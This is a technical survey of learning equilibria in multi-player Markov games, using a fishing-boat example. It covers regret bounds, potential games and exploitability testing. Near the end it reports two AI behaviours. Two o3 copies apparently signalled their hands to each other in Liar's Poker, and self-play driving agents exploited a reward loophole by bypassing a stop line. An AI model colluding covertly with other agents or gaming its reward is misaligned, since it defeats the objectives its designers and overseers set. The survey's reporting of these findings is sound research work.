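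A weaker definition of regret may avoid the difficulty. Foster and colleagues credit Erez and colleagues with an independent algorithm that has low regret when players may deviate only to Markov policies. Yorulmaz and colleagues cite a 2025 version of that work but describe a narrower result, in which players may affect each other's losses but not the transitions. Boats that share a fish stock do not meet this condition. Yorulmaz and colleagues list the general case with Markov deviations as open.

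### Learning without any shared signal

The theorems of Foster and colleagues do not rule out very long lists. Yorulmaz and colleagues give an algorithm that produces such a list without the players sharing random numbers or seeing each other's policies. In its simplest version, the players have full feedback, meaning that after each episode they learn the exact expected result of each of their own actions in every state, given the others' current policies. They then shift probability towards the better actions, using the latest results as a forecast for the next episode.

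The main difficulty is that the importance of each state keeps changing. A boat that fishes lightly in the first five seasons may often find a high stock in season 6, but how often depends on what the other boats do in those seasons, and they are still learning. When these frequencies change, regret that was low enough at each stock level may no longer be low enough.

Yorulmaz and colleagues therefore make policies for earlier steps change more slowly. The step size, which controls how far a policy can move after one episode, is

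η_h = η_0 · T^(−α_h), with α_h = (3(H − h) + 1)/(3H + 1),

where T is the number of episodes and η_0 is a free constant. For ten seasons and T = 10^31, the step size is η_0/10 in season 10, η_0/10,000 in season 9, and η_0/10^28 in season 1. Each season's step size is a thousandth of the next season's.

The analysis explains why this takes so long. Leaving out constants, an average regret of δ requires that:

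- each step's policy moves at most δ times as fast as that of the next step, so that later policies can adapt before the frequencies change much;
- the last step size is at most δ^(1/3), so that results change little between episodes and the forecasts are good;
- T is at least 1/(δ · η_1), so that even the policy for the first step has time to learn.

The first two conditions make the first step size equal to δ^(H − 1 + 1/3). The third then gives T = δ^−(H + 1/3), so average regret falls as T^(−3/(3H+1)). This rate is T^(−3/4) with one step (H = 1) and T^(−3/31) with ten (H = 10). With ten steps, halving the average regret takes about 1,300 times as many episodes.

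With constants, the theorem guarantees an ε-approximate CCE after (C/ε)^(H + 1/3) episodes, where

C = 2H · log(A + 1)/η_0 + 12 · m · H³ · log(A + 1) + η_0 · H³ + 144 · η_0³ · m² · H⁷.

For the ten boats, the second term alone is about 215,000, whatever the value of η_0. The best choice, η_0 ≈ 0.003, gives C ≈ 231,000. For ε = 1, the bound is then

231,000^(31/3) ≈ 2.6 × 10^55 episodes.

With η_0 = 1, it would be about 2 × 10^115. These numbers are guarantees, and the boats may need far fewer episodes, but nobody has measured how many. In the paper's tests on four small games, the error fell over 1,000 episodes with full feedback.

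### Learning from play alone

Boats that see only the states they visit and their own actions and rewards have to estimate the results of their actions. In the second version of the algorithm, Yorulmaz and colleagues let the players repeat the same policies for a block of episodes before each update. Every action keeps a small minimum probability so that the players continue to test it. For the ten boats and ε = 1, the theorem requires more than 10^61 updates.

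The theorem also requires that play reaches every state at every step with probability at least κ, whatever policies the players use, as long as every action gets at least its minimum probability. This is much stronger than Brown's condition, which only concerns random play. Suppose the stock can reach its highest level only if all ten boats choose the lightest fishing in the same season. Under random play, this has a probability of 1 in 9,765,625. But the minimum probability of an action is only 0.00025, so if every boat chooses the lightest fishing that rarely, the probability falls to about 10^−36, and κ can be no larger than that. The length of a block grows like 1/κ.

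### Discounted games and the matching hardness result

In a discounted game, the players can run the same algorithm on a truncated version of the game. For a fixed discount factor γ, the length of the truncated game grows only like log(1/ε). The number of episodes is then quasi-polynomial in 1/ε, meaning the exponent of 1/ε grows with log(1/ε) instead of staying fixed.

For γ = 1/2 and ε = 0.1, six steps are enough and the exponent is 6.3. For ε = 0.001, twelve steps are enough and the exponent is 12.3. But for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the truncated game has 757 steps, so the exponent is about 757. The bound is useful in theory for a fixed γ but not for patient players.

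Yorulmaz and colleagues also prove that, for every fixed rational γ, there is unlikely to be a polynomial-time algorithm that always finds a polynomially long list of separate Markov policies that forms a sufficiently accurate CCE. The allowed error shrinks polynomially as the game grows. Like the theorems of Foster and colleagues, the result covers even algorithms that control all players.

The proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, which states that the path problem behind PPAD takes exponential time. The October 2026 disproof of the ordinary exponential time hypothesis also disproved this assumption as literally stated, because one can write a path problem of size n as a logical formula with a number of variables proportional to n. The hardness result still holds under the weaker assumption that the path problem takes nearly exponential time, which is all that the underlying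 theorem by Rubinstein requires.

These upper and lower bounds are compatible. The hard games of Foster and colleagues have more steps as they grow, and the layered algorithm's running time is exponential in the number of steps, so its lists are longer than those the hardness theorems exclude. For a fixed number of steps, the running time is polynomial in the number of players and in 1/ε, which the theorems do not rule out. In discounted games, the algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time, and the hardness result excludes only polynomial time. Yorulmaz and colleagues leave open exactly how much time is needed between these limits.

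### Much faster learning with a shared signal

Full feedback is much more useful if the players can also coordinate when they play the result. Yorulmaz and Başar (2025), in *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*, combine it with V-learning's output procedure. The error after T rounds is at most of order

H^(7/2) · m · (log A)² · log T / T.

With the paper's constants, this guarantees an error of at most 1 for the ten boats after about 131 billion rounds. Halving the error takes slightly more than twice as many rounds.

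| Method | What players learn about their own actions | Shared random numbers | Bound for ten boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-learning | results of the actions they took | to play the result | 10 million episodes |
| PLL | results of the actions they took | to play the result | 10^42 episodes |
| Yorulmaz and Başar | exact expected results of all actions | to play the result | 131 billion rounds |
| Layered step sizes | exact expected results of all actions | never | 2.6 × 10^55 episodes |

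The bounds for V-learning and PLL leave out constants and logarithms, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

The new method is fast because the players' policies change gradually, so the last round predicts the next one well. Each player also lowers their learning rate when their recent choices have done much better than every fixed action. The best earlier bound for a CCE scaled as (log T)^5/T and held only after a minimum number of rounds. Yorulmaz and Başar put the constant in this minimum at about 10^8, which makes it around five trillion rounds for the ten boats.

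Each round of this method is a step of computation, and the method assumes that players can look up the exact expected rewards and transitions for each of their own actions. Players who must estimate them from play face the usual lower bound, which grows like 1/ε², so their error cannot keep falling like log T/T. The paper's experiments use nine games with two players, two states and two steps, in which the players' actions do not affect the transitions. They do not test learning from sampled play, which Yorulmaz and Başar leave for future work.

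## Games in which a Nash equilibrium can be learned

For games with more than two players, every algorithm so far either learns only a CE or CCE or has to try every joint action. Some games have a structure that lets players do better, and the table lists what they can learn in these games without trying every joint action.

| Structure | Condition | What players can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Markov potential game | one function tracks every player's gain from changing policy | a Nash equilibrium |
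| Independent chains | players affect only their own states | a CCE, or a Nash equilibrium if it is stable |
| Single controller | one player alone affects the state | a CCE |
| Zero-sum network game with a single controller | rewards come from two-player games and add up to zero | a Nash equilibrium |
| Strict equilibrium | every deviation costs the player who deviates | that equilibrium, from a start close to it |

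### Potential games

Suppose three boats each choose a northern or a southern fishing ground. A boat's catch depends on how many boats are at its ground:

| Boats at the ground | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch per boat, north | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Catch per boat, south | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

We can add the entries for both grounds, each from one boat up to the number of boats there. With one boat in the north and two in the south, the sum is 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4 = 2.0. If a southern boat moves north, its catch rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and the sum rises by the same 0.2, to 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.7 = 2.2. A move always removes the last entry at the old ground and adds the next one at the new ground, so the sum changes by exactly as much as the moving boat's catch.

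A function with this property is called a potential. Its highest value here is 2.2, reached when two boats are in the north and one is in the south. No boat can then gain by moving, so this arrangement is a Nash equilibrium. The potential differs from the total catch, which is 1.9.

In a Markov potential game, the same holds for whole policies. There is a function Φ such that, for every player i and all policies,

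V_i(π′_i, π_−i) − V_i(π_i, π_−i) = Φ(π′_i, π_−i) − Φ(π_i, π_−i).

Song and colleagues require this only from the starting state. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, require it from every state of a discounted game. They prove that such a game always has a Nash equilibrium in deterministic policies. The simplest examples are games in which all players receive the same reward, and there Φ is their common value.

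The game between the three boats still has a potential over many seasons if the catches depend on the weather and the boats do not affect the weather. Φ is then the expected sum of the seasonal potentials. More generally, Leonardos and colleagues state that a stochastic game has a potential if every state has one and actions do not affect the transitions.

### A potential in every state is not enough

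In each state of the two-season bay, a boat's immediate reward depends only on its own action, so the sum of the boats' immediate rewards is a potential for that state. But the game as a whole has no potential.

To see this, let both boats fish lightly in the first season. In the second, boat 1 fishes lightly and boat 2 heavily. The boats then make four changes, one at a time:

| Change | Total before | Total after | Gain |
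|---|---|---|---|
| Boat 1 switches to heavy fishing in season 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Boat 2 switches to heavy fishing in season 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | +0.3 |
| Boat 1 switches back | 1.3 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Boat 2 switches back | 1.8 | 1.5 | −0.3 |

Both boats end with their original policies, so a potential would have to return to its original value, but the gains add up to 0.1 instead of 0. Boat 1's second-season choice matters less when boat 2 is likely to have emptied the bay, and boat 2's total does not reflect this effect.

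Leonardos and colleagues construct other examples, including cooperative ones. They also show that, conversely, a Markov potential game can contain states in which the players' immediate interests are completely opposed.

### Improving one player at a time

If a game has a potential, players can find a Nash equilibrium by taking turns. Song and colleagues do this with an algorithm called Nash-CA. All players start with deterministic policies and repeat three steps:

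1. **Measure.** Play the current policies for about H²/ε² episodes and average each player's total reward.
2. **Improve.** Let each player in turn run a single-player learning algorithm while the others keep their policies fixed. This takes about H³ · S · A_i / ε² episodes for small ε. Then measure the player's new total.
3. **Switch.** If the largest measured gain is above ε/2, the player with that gain adopts the new policy and everybody else keeps the old one. Otherwise, stop.

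Even with measurement errors, each switch raises Φ by at least ε/4. If Φ lies between 0 and Φ_max, the players stop after at most 4Φ_max/ε rounds. Φ_max is at most m · H, which is 100 for ten boats and ten seasons, so they need at most 400 rounds for ε = 1.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total is

Φ_max · H³ · S · ΣA_i / ε³ + Φ_max · H³ · S² · ΣA_i / ε² episodes.

For a potential game of the same size as the running example, the two terms are 100 million and 2 billion. Optimistic Nash value iteration, which tries every joint action, has a bound of 39 trillion. This bound grows more slowly as ε shrinks, but it is the smaller of the two bounds only when ε is below about 0.000003.

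Song and colleagues also prove that any algorithm needs at least about H² · ΣA_i / ε² episodes to find a deterministic Nash equilibrium, even if all players share the same reward. For ten boats, this bound is only 5,000 episodes, which is below the single-player lower bound of 100,000. It exceeds the single-player bound only with more than 200 identical boats. The gap between 100,000 and 2.1 billion leaves much room for better algorithms.

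Nash-CA requires all players to follow the same schedule. If two boats learn at the same time, each can make a change that would be an improvement on its own, but the two changes together hurt both boats.

### Improving all players at once

With policy gradient, all players update their strategies at the same time instead of taking turns. Each player calculates how their expected total reward would change if they slightly raised the probability of each action in each state. They then move their probabilities a small step in the direction that increases this total fastest, adjusting them if necessary so that they remain valid probabilities.

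In a Markov potential game, a small change in one player's policy changes that player's value and the potential Φ by the same amount. When each player takes a gradient step on its own value, the players together therefore take a gradient step on Φ. Leonardos and colleagues prove that the players reach an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium after about 1/ε² updates if they know their gradients exactly. If they estimate the gradients from play, the bound is about 1/ε⁶. Making ε ten times smaller then multiplies the bound by a million, while the leading term of Nash-CA's bound grows by a factor of a thousand.

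The proof must also rule out policies that a large change can improve but no small change can. For a single player facing fixed opponents, the gain from any new policy is at most a constant times the gain the gradient predicts. This constant, the mismatch coefficient, is large if some policies often reach a state that others rarely reach. If the current policies reach a state in one of 1,000 plays and another policy reaches it in every play, the coefficient is at least 1,000. Song and colleagues avoid this coefficient because their single-player algorithm explores deliberately.

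### Approximate potentials

Few real games have an exact potential. Guo and colleagues (2025) allow the change in a player's value to differ from the change in the potential by up to α. A game with α = 0 has an exact potential.

In the two-season bay, α is at least 0.11. If boat 1 alternates between "light, then heavy" and "heavy, then light", while boat 2 alternates between always fishing lightly and always fishing heavily, the gains from the four changes add up to −0.45. Each change can account for at most α of this total, so 4α must be at least 0.45.

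Nash-CA still works if α is small. A switch that raises a player's total by ε/4 raises the potential by at least ε/4 − α, so the players eventually stop switching if α is below ε/4. In the bay, this argument can cover only errors above 0.45.

Guo and colleagues assume that players know the exact value of every action. Etesami's *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) instead lets players learn from their own realised costs in a discounted game. His algorithms make actions with low estimated costs more likely, while keeping every action's probability above a fixed minimum. In one version, the players keep their policies fixed until they have visited every state often enough. In the other, the game runs continuously, and each player receives one cost per step and immediately updates their policy for the current state.

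The bounds limit the average amount a player could gain by deviating from the policies used in training. This average falls like T^(−1/4) in the first version and T^(−2/15) in the second. Making it ten times smaller requires a T 10,000 times as large at the first rate and about 32 million times as large at the second.

More play does not remove the whole error, because the bounds also contain terms that depend on α, on any bias in the cost estimates, and on how much one player can change the probabilities of the next state. In the bay, this last quantity is 0.7, because boat 1 can lower the probability of a full bay from 0.8 to 0.1 if boat 2 fishes heavily. Etesami avoids the mismatch coefficient but assumes that play regularly reaches every state under any policies that respect the minimum probabilities.

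The remaining error is small in some congestion games. For example, each fishing ground may have its own stock, which depends on how many boats fish there. If the boats affect the stocks only slightly, the game is close to one with an exact potential, and the error shrinks to zero as the boats' effect on the stocks does. Etesami applies the same model to job scheduling, where users choose among machines whose queues and speeds vary.

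The four-change test can also use data from play. Two players each try two policies, in all four combinations, while everyone else's policies stay fixed. For ten-step games with rewards between 0 and 1, about 18,500 episodes of each combination are enough to estimate the sum of the gains to within 0.4 with 95% confidence. An estimated sum of 2 would then show that α is at least 0.4. A sum near zero proves much less, because the test covers only two of each player's many policies.

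### Independent chains

In a game with independent chains, each player has their own state, which only they can affect. Rewards may still depend on everybody's states and actions. *Scalable and Independent Learning of Nash Equilibrium Policies in n-Player Stochastic Games* (Qin and Etesami, 2023) gives the example of households with solar panels and batteries. A household that has stored 3 units of energy and uses 5 buys 2 from the utility. If its panels then produce 4 units, it starts the next day with 4. Its actions do not affect its neighbours' batteries, but everybody's demand affects the price.

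Players in these games maximise their long-run average reward and see only their own state, action and reward. This simplifies learning because a player can describe a policy by its occupancy measure, the long-run fraction of time the player spends taking each action in each state.

For example, suppose a boat's engine is either good or worn. Light fishing wears out a good engine with probability 0.1, and heavy fishing does so with probability 0.5. A boat with a worn engine stays in port, where the crew repairs it with probability 0.5 per season. Let h, l and w be the fractions of seasons spent fishing heavily, fishing lightly and in port. These add up to 1, and engines must wear out as often as the crew repairs them, so

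0.5h + 0.1l = 0.5w.

A boat that always fishes heavily when it can has h = w = 0.5. One that always fishes lightly has l = 0.833 and w = 0.167. Every other policy gives a point on the line between these two.

If heavy fishing earns 1 and light fishing earns 0.5, the average reward is h + 0.5l, where h and l are the fractions of time spent fishing heavily and lightly. This reward is linear in the occupancy measure but not in the action probabilities. Always fishing heavily earns 0.5 on average and always fishing lightly earns 0.417, but choosing between them with a fair coin each time earns 0.469, which is above the midpoint of 0.458.

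Because the chains are independent, the long-run probability of any combination of states and actions is the product of the players' individual probabilities. Each player's average reward is therefore linear in their own occupancy measure when the others' are fixed. The stochastic game becomes a one-shot game in which each player chooses a point from a fixed set, and the usual low-regret methods apply.

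### Learning from one continuing play

Players who do not know their transition probabilities also do not know which occupancy measures are possible. In Qin and Etesami's algorithm, each player therefore keeps a confidence set of the transition probabilities that fit their own counts, as in UCSG, and considers every occupancy measure that is possible under at least one member of the set.

Their algorithm divides play into episodes in which no player changes policy, and all players must receive a signal when an episode ends. One term in the bound on the number of episodes is (Σ A_i · S_i²)² / ε², where S_i is the number of player i's own states. For ten boats with the engine above and a permitted error of 0.1 in the average reward, this term is 640,000. It grows with the square of the number of players, while the number of joint states doubles with each boat. The guarantee for arbitrary rewards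 uses a weaker measure of error than the definition of an approximate Nash equilibrium.

Etesami (2026), in *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains*, removes both the episodes and the signal. At every step, each player does the following:

1. **Act.** Choose an action with the policy that corresponds to the current occupancy measure.
2. **Estimate.** Divide the reward by the estimated fraction of time spent on this state and action, to make up for seeing the result of only one action.
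3. **Count.** Record the transition. Update the confidence set only when the count for some state and action reaches 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.
4. **Improve.** Move the occupancy measure a small step towards higher reward, then project it back onto the set of measures that still seem possible.

Policies change at every step, so the players' states never quite settle into the long-run frequencies that the analysis uses. Etesami handles this by looking back over a short window, in which the policies change so little that the states behave almost as if the policies were fixed. Larger policy changes are rare because each player updates its confidence sets only when a count doubles, and players can update at different times.

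Average regret then falls as T^(−1/2) for any rewards, so a random draw from the policies used during play is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). Low regret is hard to achieve in general stochastic games, but this difficulty does not arise with independent chains because no player can change another's transitions.

The number of steps needed depends on each player's own states and on how long the player takes to visit them all, but it is still very large. Suppose every boat must spend at least 5% of its time on each combination of engine state and action. The theorem then applies only after 6.6 trillion steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, reducing the average regret to 0.1 takes about 79 trillion steps for ten boats and four times as many for twenty.

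### When independent chains lead to a Nash equilibrium

Finding a Nash equilibrium remains PPAD-hard for arbitrary rewards, since a one-shot game is a game with independent chains in which every player has a single state. Etesami therefore adds a stability condition. There must be exactly one Nash equilibrium q*, and every other combination of occupancy measures q must satisfy

Σ_i [ V_i(q*_i, q_−i) − V_i(q_i, q_−i) ] > 0.

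The condition means that if we add up what each player would gain or lose by switching alone to their part of the equilibrium, the total is positive. The policies themselves then converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium with high probability, provided the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The result does not include a rate of convergence.

Stability is a strong assumption. It holds if each player has one policy that is strictly best whatever the others do, but it fails in a game with several equilibria, such as the choice between two fishing grounds. It also fails in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both players to flip fair coins, but the sum above is zero for every combination of policies.

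To test independence, the players can pool their records and compare seasons in which a boat had the same engine state and took the same action. If independence holds, the engine should wear out about equally often whatever the other boats did. When the seasons are split into two groups of 1,000 by what the other boats did, chance alone rarely makes the two frequencies differ by more than 0.045.

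The players' next states must also be independent of each other. The next states of two households on the same street are not independent, even if neither household affects the other, because the same clouds pass over both. Qin and Etesami therefore describe households that are far apart. Once players have a candidate equilibrium, they can test stability by estimating the sum for many combinations of policies. One clearly negative estimate is enough to reject the stability condition.

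### Games with a single controller

In a single-controller game, every player may affect the rewards, but only one player affects the transitions. For example, a regulator's quota might determine the fish stock while boats compete over where to catch their share.

Brown gives an efficient learning method for games with a fixed number of steps in which only one player, the controller, can influence future states. Each of the other players therefore runs a bandit algorithm that counts only immediate rewards. The controller's rewards change as the others learn, but the transitions stay the same. Algorithms with low regret exist for this problem, but not for the one in which opponents also change the transitions.

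All players then have low regret, and a uniform draw from the policies they played is an approximate normal-form CCE. The policies may differ from step to step, and players need no shared random numbers while they learn. The number of episodes is polynomial in the numbers of steps, states and actions. The other players' part of the bound is S² · A³ / ε⁴, ignoring constants and logarithms, where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions per player and ε is the error per step. For 20 states, five actions and ε = 0.1, this part comes to 500 million episodes.

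The hardness result of Farina and colleagues for stationary CCE applies to discounted games of this kind. The table compares it with the easier cases:

| Length of play | Form of the CCE | Difficulty of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| H steps | a draw from separate policies that may change with the step | polynomial |
| Discounted | one shared draw at the start, which selects a stationary policy for each player | polynomial |
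| Discounted | one stationary rule that correlates actions within each state | PPAD-hard |

The hardness result holds for two players with two actions each and any fixed discount factor that is at least 1/16 and below 1. With a factor of 1/16, 15 out of 16 plays end after one step. The conditions on the error are the same as in Daskalakis and colleagues' hardness proof for turn-based games.

Neither paper offers a general method for finding a Nash equilibrium, but Farina and colleagues cite exceptions for two-player games in which the players' rewards are opposite or identical. In these games, fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of the other's past actions, converges to a stationary Nash equilibrium.

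One can test for a single controller by holding the state and the controller's action fixed and checking whether the other players' actions change the frequencies of the next states. Varying all the other players' actions together is best. If nine boats each change a probability by 0.01, testing one boat at a time may miss the effect, but comparing all nine fishing lightly with all nine fishing heavily could reveal a difference of 0.09.

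### Zero-sum games on networks

In a network game, each player plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour and receives the sum of the rewards from these games. If all players' rewards always add up to zero, one can derive a Nash equilibrium directly from a coarse correlated equilibrium.

Suppose each player in a one-shot game of this kind randomises independently, with the same action frequencies as in a CCE. A player who commits to one action earns the same against these independent players as against the CCE, because the payoff from each two-player game depends on only one neighbour's frequencies. By the definition of a CCE, no such commitment earns a player more than the CCE does. The CCE payoffs sum to zero, so the players' best commitments earn at most zero in total. The independent policies also earn zero in total, and each player's best commitment earns at least as much as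 their independent policy. The two must therefore be equal for every player, so no player can gain by deviating.

If the CCE has an error of ε, a player can gain at most m · ε from deviating. Ten players who want a Nash equilibrium with an error of 1 therefore need a CCE with an error of 0.1.

The argument extends to several steps if one player controls the transitions. The value of the next state then depends only on the controller's action, so including it adds only a two-player interaction. If two players controlled the transitions, a third player's future reward would depend on both of their actions, and the game would no longer split into two-player interactions. Farina and colleagues cite an efficient method for computing Nash equilibria of these single-controller games with policies that may change from step to step.

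The records of play show directly whether rewards add up to zero. One can test for separate two-player games by changing one neighbour's action and measuring the effect on a player's reward. The effect should be the same whatever the other neighbours do.

### Policy gradient close to an equilibrium

Policy gradient can also find a Nash equilibrium in a game without any of these structures if it starts close enough to a suitable equilibrium. *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022) proves this for games that stop with positive probability after every step. The players use stationary policies and update them after each play of the game.

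The first season of the two-season bay shows which equilibria are suitable, assuming that both boats will fish heavily in the second. Let x and y be the probabilities that boats 1 and 2 fish lightly. Boat 1 gains 0.2 − 0.5y by fishing lightly rather than heavily, and boat 2 gains 0.2 − 0.5x.

Suppose the boats start at x = 0.9 and y = 0.1 and change each probability by a tenth of the corresponding gain. With each update, boat 1 becomes more likely to fish lightly and boat 2 becomes less likely to. After six updates they reach x = 1 and y = 0 exactly. This equilibrium is strict because boat 1 would lose 0.2 by deviating and boat 2 would lose 0.3.

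Policy gradient, however, moves away from the equilibrium at x = y = 0.4. If boat 1 fishes lightly a little more often than boat 2, each update increases the difference. The starting point determines which boat ends up fishing heavily.

Giannou and colleagues prove that players who start near a strict equilibrium reach it after a finite number of updates with high probability, even if they estimate gradients from single plays. This requires a small change to how the players keep their probabilities valid. Giannou and colleagues also define a broader class of equilibria that attract nearby policies at least in proportion to the distance. The squared distance to such an equilibrium falls like 1/√n after n plays, so halving the distance takes 16 times as many plays. Both results concern the policies that the players use, whereas V-learning's guarantee covers only a mixture of past policies.

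Players can test whether a candidate equilibrium is strict by measuring what each would lose by switching to another action in each state. Ten boats with 20 stock levels and five actions have 800 such alternatives under stationary policies, and every loss must be larger than its measurement error. It is harder to determine how close to the equilibrium the players must start. Training from many starting points shows how often they reach the equilibrium, but not whether they will reach it from a new one.

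## Testing the result and using it in practice

Anyone who can run the game can test a learned policy, whichever algorithm produced it. The tester freezes the policies of all players but one, trains that player to earn as much as possible, and measures how much more it earns than under the original policy. The tester repeats this for each of the m players, and the largest gain is the policy's error as an equilibrium. No theorem in the previous sections covers systems built on large neural networks, so this test is the main evidence of how close they are to an equilibrium.

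### One single-player problem for each player

Once the other players have fixed their Markov policies, the remaining player faces a single-player problem. The reward and next-state probabilities for each of that player's actions are averages over what the others do, as Yorulmaz and colleagues write out. In the two-season bay, suppose both boats flip fair coins to choose between light and heavy fishing in the first season. For boat 1, the bay survives with probability (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9 after light fishing and (0.8 + 0.1)/2 = 0.45 after heavy fishing. Boat 1's expected total is 1.4 with light fishing and 1.45 with heavy fishing. Flipping the coin gives 1.425, so the best response, heavy fishing, gains 0.025.

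A tester who knows the rewards and transitions can compute the exact gain by backward induction. For one of the ten boats in the running example, this takes about 39 billion multiplications, most of them to average over the 1,953,125 joint actions of the other nine. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses exact best responses in the same way, but only for games small enough to store in tables.

A tester who doesn't know the transitions has to run a single-player learning algorithm for each boat. Ignoring constants and logarithms, about H³ · S · A_i / ε² = 100,000 episodes are enough to find a response within 1 of the best. Ten boats need a million episodes, which is a tenth of V-learning's bound. An eleventh boat would add only another 100,000, so testing avoids the curse of multiagents. In small games, testing also bounds the true gain from above and below. If the learned response gains 0.3,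 the true gain is very likely between 0.3 and 1.3.

The tester then needs fresh episodes to measure the gains, because reusing the training episodes in which each response was chosen as the best would overstate them. One batch in which every boat follows the policy gives the earnings of all ten, and each deviating boat needs its own batch. With about 33,400 episodes in each of these 11 batches, all 20 averages are within 0.1 of their true values with 95% confidence.

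Papers often report a single number, exploitability, which Fan and Farina (2026) define in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* as the average gain over all n players. They point out that an average of at most ε guarantees only that no player can gain more than n · ε. With ten boats, an average of 0.1 could mean that one boat can gain 1 and the others nothing.

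### Attackers that miss the best response

In large games, the tester usually trains a neural network as the attacker. Apart from measurement error, the network's gain is only a lower bound on the possible gain, because a better attacker might succeed even if this one gains nothing.

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, show how large the difference can be. They attacked simple policies in a version of two-player poker for which they could work out the true gains. Their own attacker combines a neural network with search, and they compared it with local best response, an older method that relies on a poker-specific rule of thumb. The gains are in big blinds per game, added over both seats:

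| Policy under attack | True gain | Network with search | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Each attacker misses about a third of the gain in one of the two cases. A tester should therefore use several attackers and report the largest gain any of them finds.

Timbers and colleagues also suggest recording how much training an attacker needs. A strong chess program that loses to one obscure line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, but its weakness is much harder to find.

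Training runs can also differ widely. *GARIP* (2026) tests two-player programs by freezing each one and training a new attacker against it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient method. In one game, the attackers' average return was −1.72 ± 2.22 against plain self-play and −0.04 ± 2.84 against a method that trains on past opponents. The difference between the averages is smaller than either spread, so a single attack on each program could easily have ranked them in the wrong order.

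### Working out what the others were told

If a shared signal links the players' actions over several steps, a deviating player can learn about the signal from what the others do, so the attacker needs a memory.

Suppose a boat and its rival each choose the northern or the southern fishing ground for ten seasons. The boat earns 1 in a season when it has a ground to itself and 0 when it shares. At the start, a mediator flips a fair coin to pick a ground and sends the rival there in all ten seasons. Each season, the mediator directs the boat to the free ground with probability 0.8 and to the rival's ground otherwise. If the boat always obeys, its expected total is 8.

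| What the deviating boat uses | Expected total | Gain over obeying |
|---|---|---|
| The season number only | 5 | −3 |
| Also the results of past seasons | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| Also its own recommendations | 9.8 | 1.8 |

A boat without memory meets the rival half the time, whichever grounds it chooses. If the boat has memory, it guesses which ground to fish in the first season, learns from its earnings where the rival is, and has a ground to itself for the other nine seasons. If it also hears its recommendation, it follows that recommendation in the first season and earns 0.8 instead of 0.5.

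A tester who trained only Markov attackers would conclude that this scheme is an exact CCE, although its true error is at least 1.5. To test for a CE, the tester must also show the attacker its recommendations, which here raises the gain to 1.8.

The form of the learned policy determines how much work this takes. Q-FTRL and policy replay produce policies that draw new random numbers at every step, so past draws don't help predict the next one and the attacker needs only the current state and step. V-learning's policy links the draws, so the attacker needs the history. The tester can instead tell the attacker after each season which training episode the others replayed, as Jin and colleagues assume in their proof. If the best response gains little even with this extra information, the policy passes, but finding that response takes a lot of computation because it must also account for the episode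 number.

### Liar's Poker: a deviation test with three players

*Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) reports a deviation test on Solly, a program that plays a small version of Liar's Poker with more than two players. Each player holds three digits between 1 and 3 and bids on how often a digit occurs across all hands. The last bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the bid was right and pays one unit to each if it was wrong.

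Solly learned by playing billions of hands against itself. Its training method, regularised Nash dynamics, adjusts the rewards to keep the policy close to a reference policy and updates that reference from time to time. The method is guaranteed to converge for two players but not for three.

Dewey and colleagues froze two copies of Solly and trained an attacker in the remaining seat for a million steps, using a separate attacker for each seat. The attackers earned about 1.0 per round against an early version of Solly. Against later versions they earned about 0.25, with no material difference between seats. Three copies of Solly earn zero on average across the seats, so 0.25 is the attackers' average gain over playing as Solly. A player who won every round with a successful bid would earn 2. An attacker with hidden layers four times as large did no better, but they still describe the result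 as a lower bound.

Solly also played 100 hands against two expert humans. It won 0.17 units per hand with a standard error of 0.15, which is too large to show that Solly was better than its opponents.

A deviation test that changes one player's policy at a time cannot detect what two players might gain by changing together. In another match, which illustrates this limit, Solly played against two copies of OpenAI's o3 language model. One copy won 15 units per 100 rounds, the other lost 12, and Solly lost 3. Dewey and colleagues suspect that the copies' bids revealed their hands to each other, because both followed the same deterministic strategy.

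### Larger systems without such a test

Fan and Farina trained a program to play Dou Dizhu, a card game in which one landlord plays against two peasants. Training took about 2.65 billion steps, or 55 hours on four graphics processors. Over 100,000 deals, with one program playing the landlord and the other playing both peasants, it beat PerfectDou, the strongest earlier program, by an average of 0.152 points. Fan and Farina computed exact exploitability only in smaller two-player games, where their method reduced it by more than 15% compared with well-tuned alternatives.

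Driving simulations have many more players. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained up to 150 road users at once in the Gigaflow simulator. A single neural network with six million parameters controlled every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian. Training covered more than a trillion state transitions and 1.6 billion kilometres, and took under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

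The resulting policy achieved the best results to date on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. When it controlled every vehicle in simulated traffic, with settings that put safety first, a vehicle drove more than three million kilometres on average between incidents. These measurements do not show whether one vehicle could gain by driving differently from the rest.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) used a similar method on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with 32 vehicles in each scene. On one set of test routes, its two models had driving scores of 29 and 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had not trained on the simulator's maps.

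They also found a loophole in their rewards. The simulator penalised vehicles for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the intersection, and some vehicles drove around it through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected. A deviation test would not have revealed the problem because it uses the same rewards, and even an exact equilibrium of the programmed game could include this behaviour.

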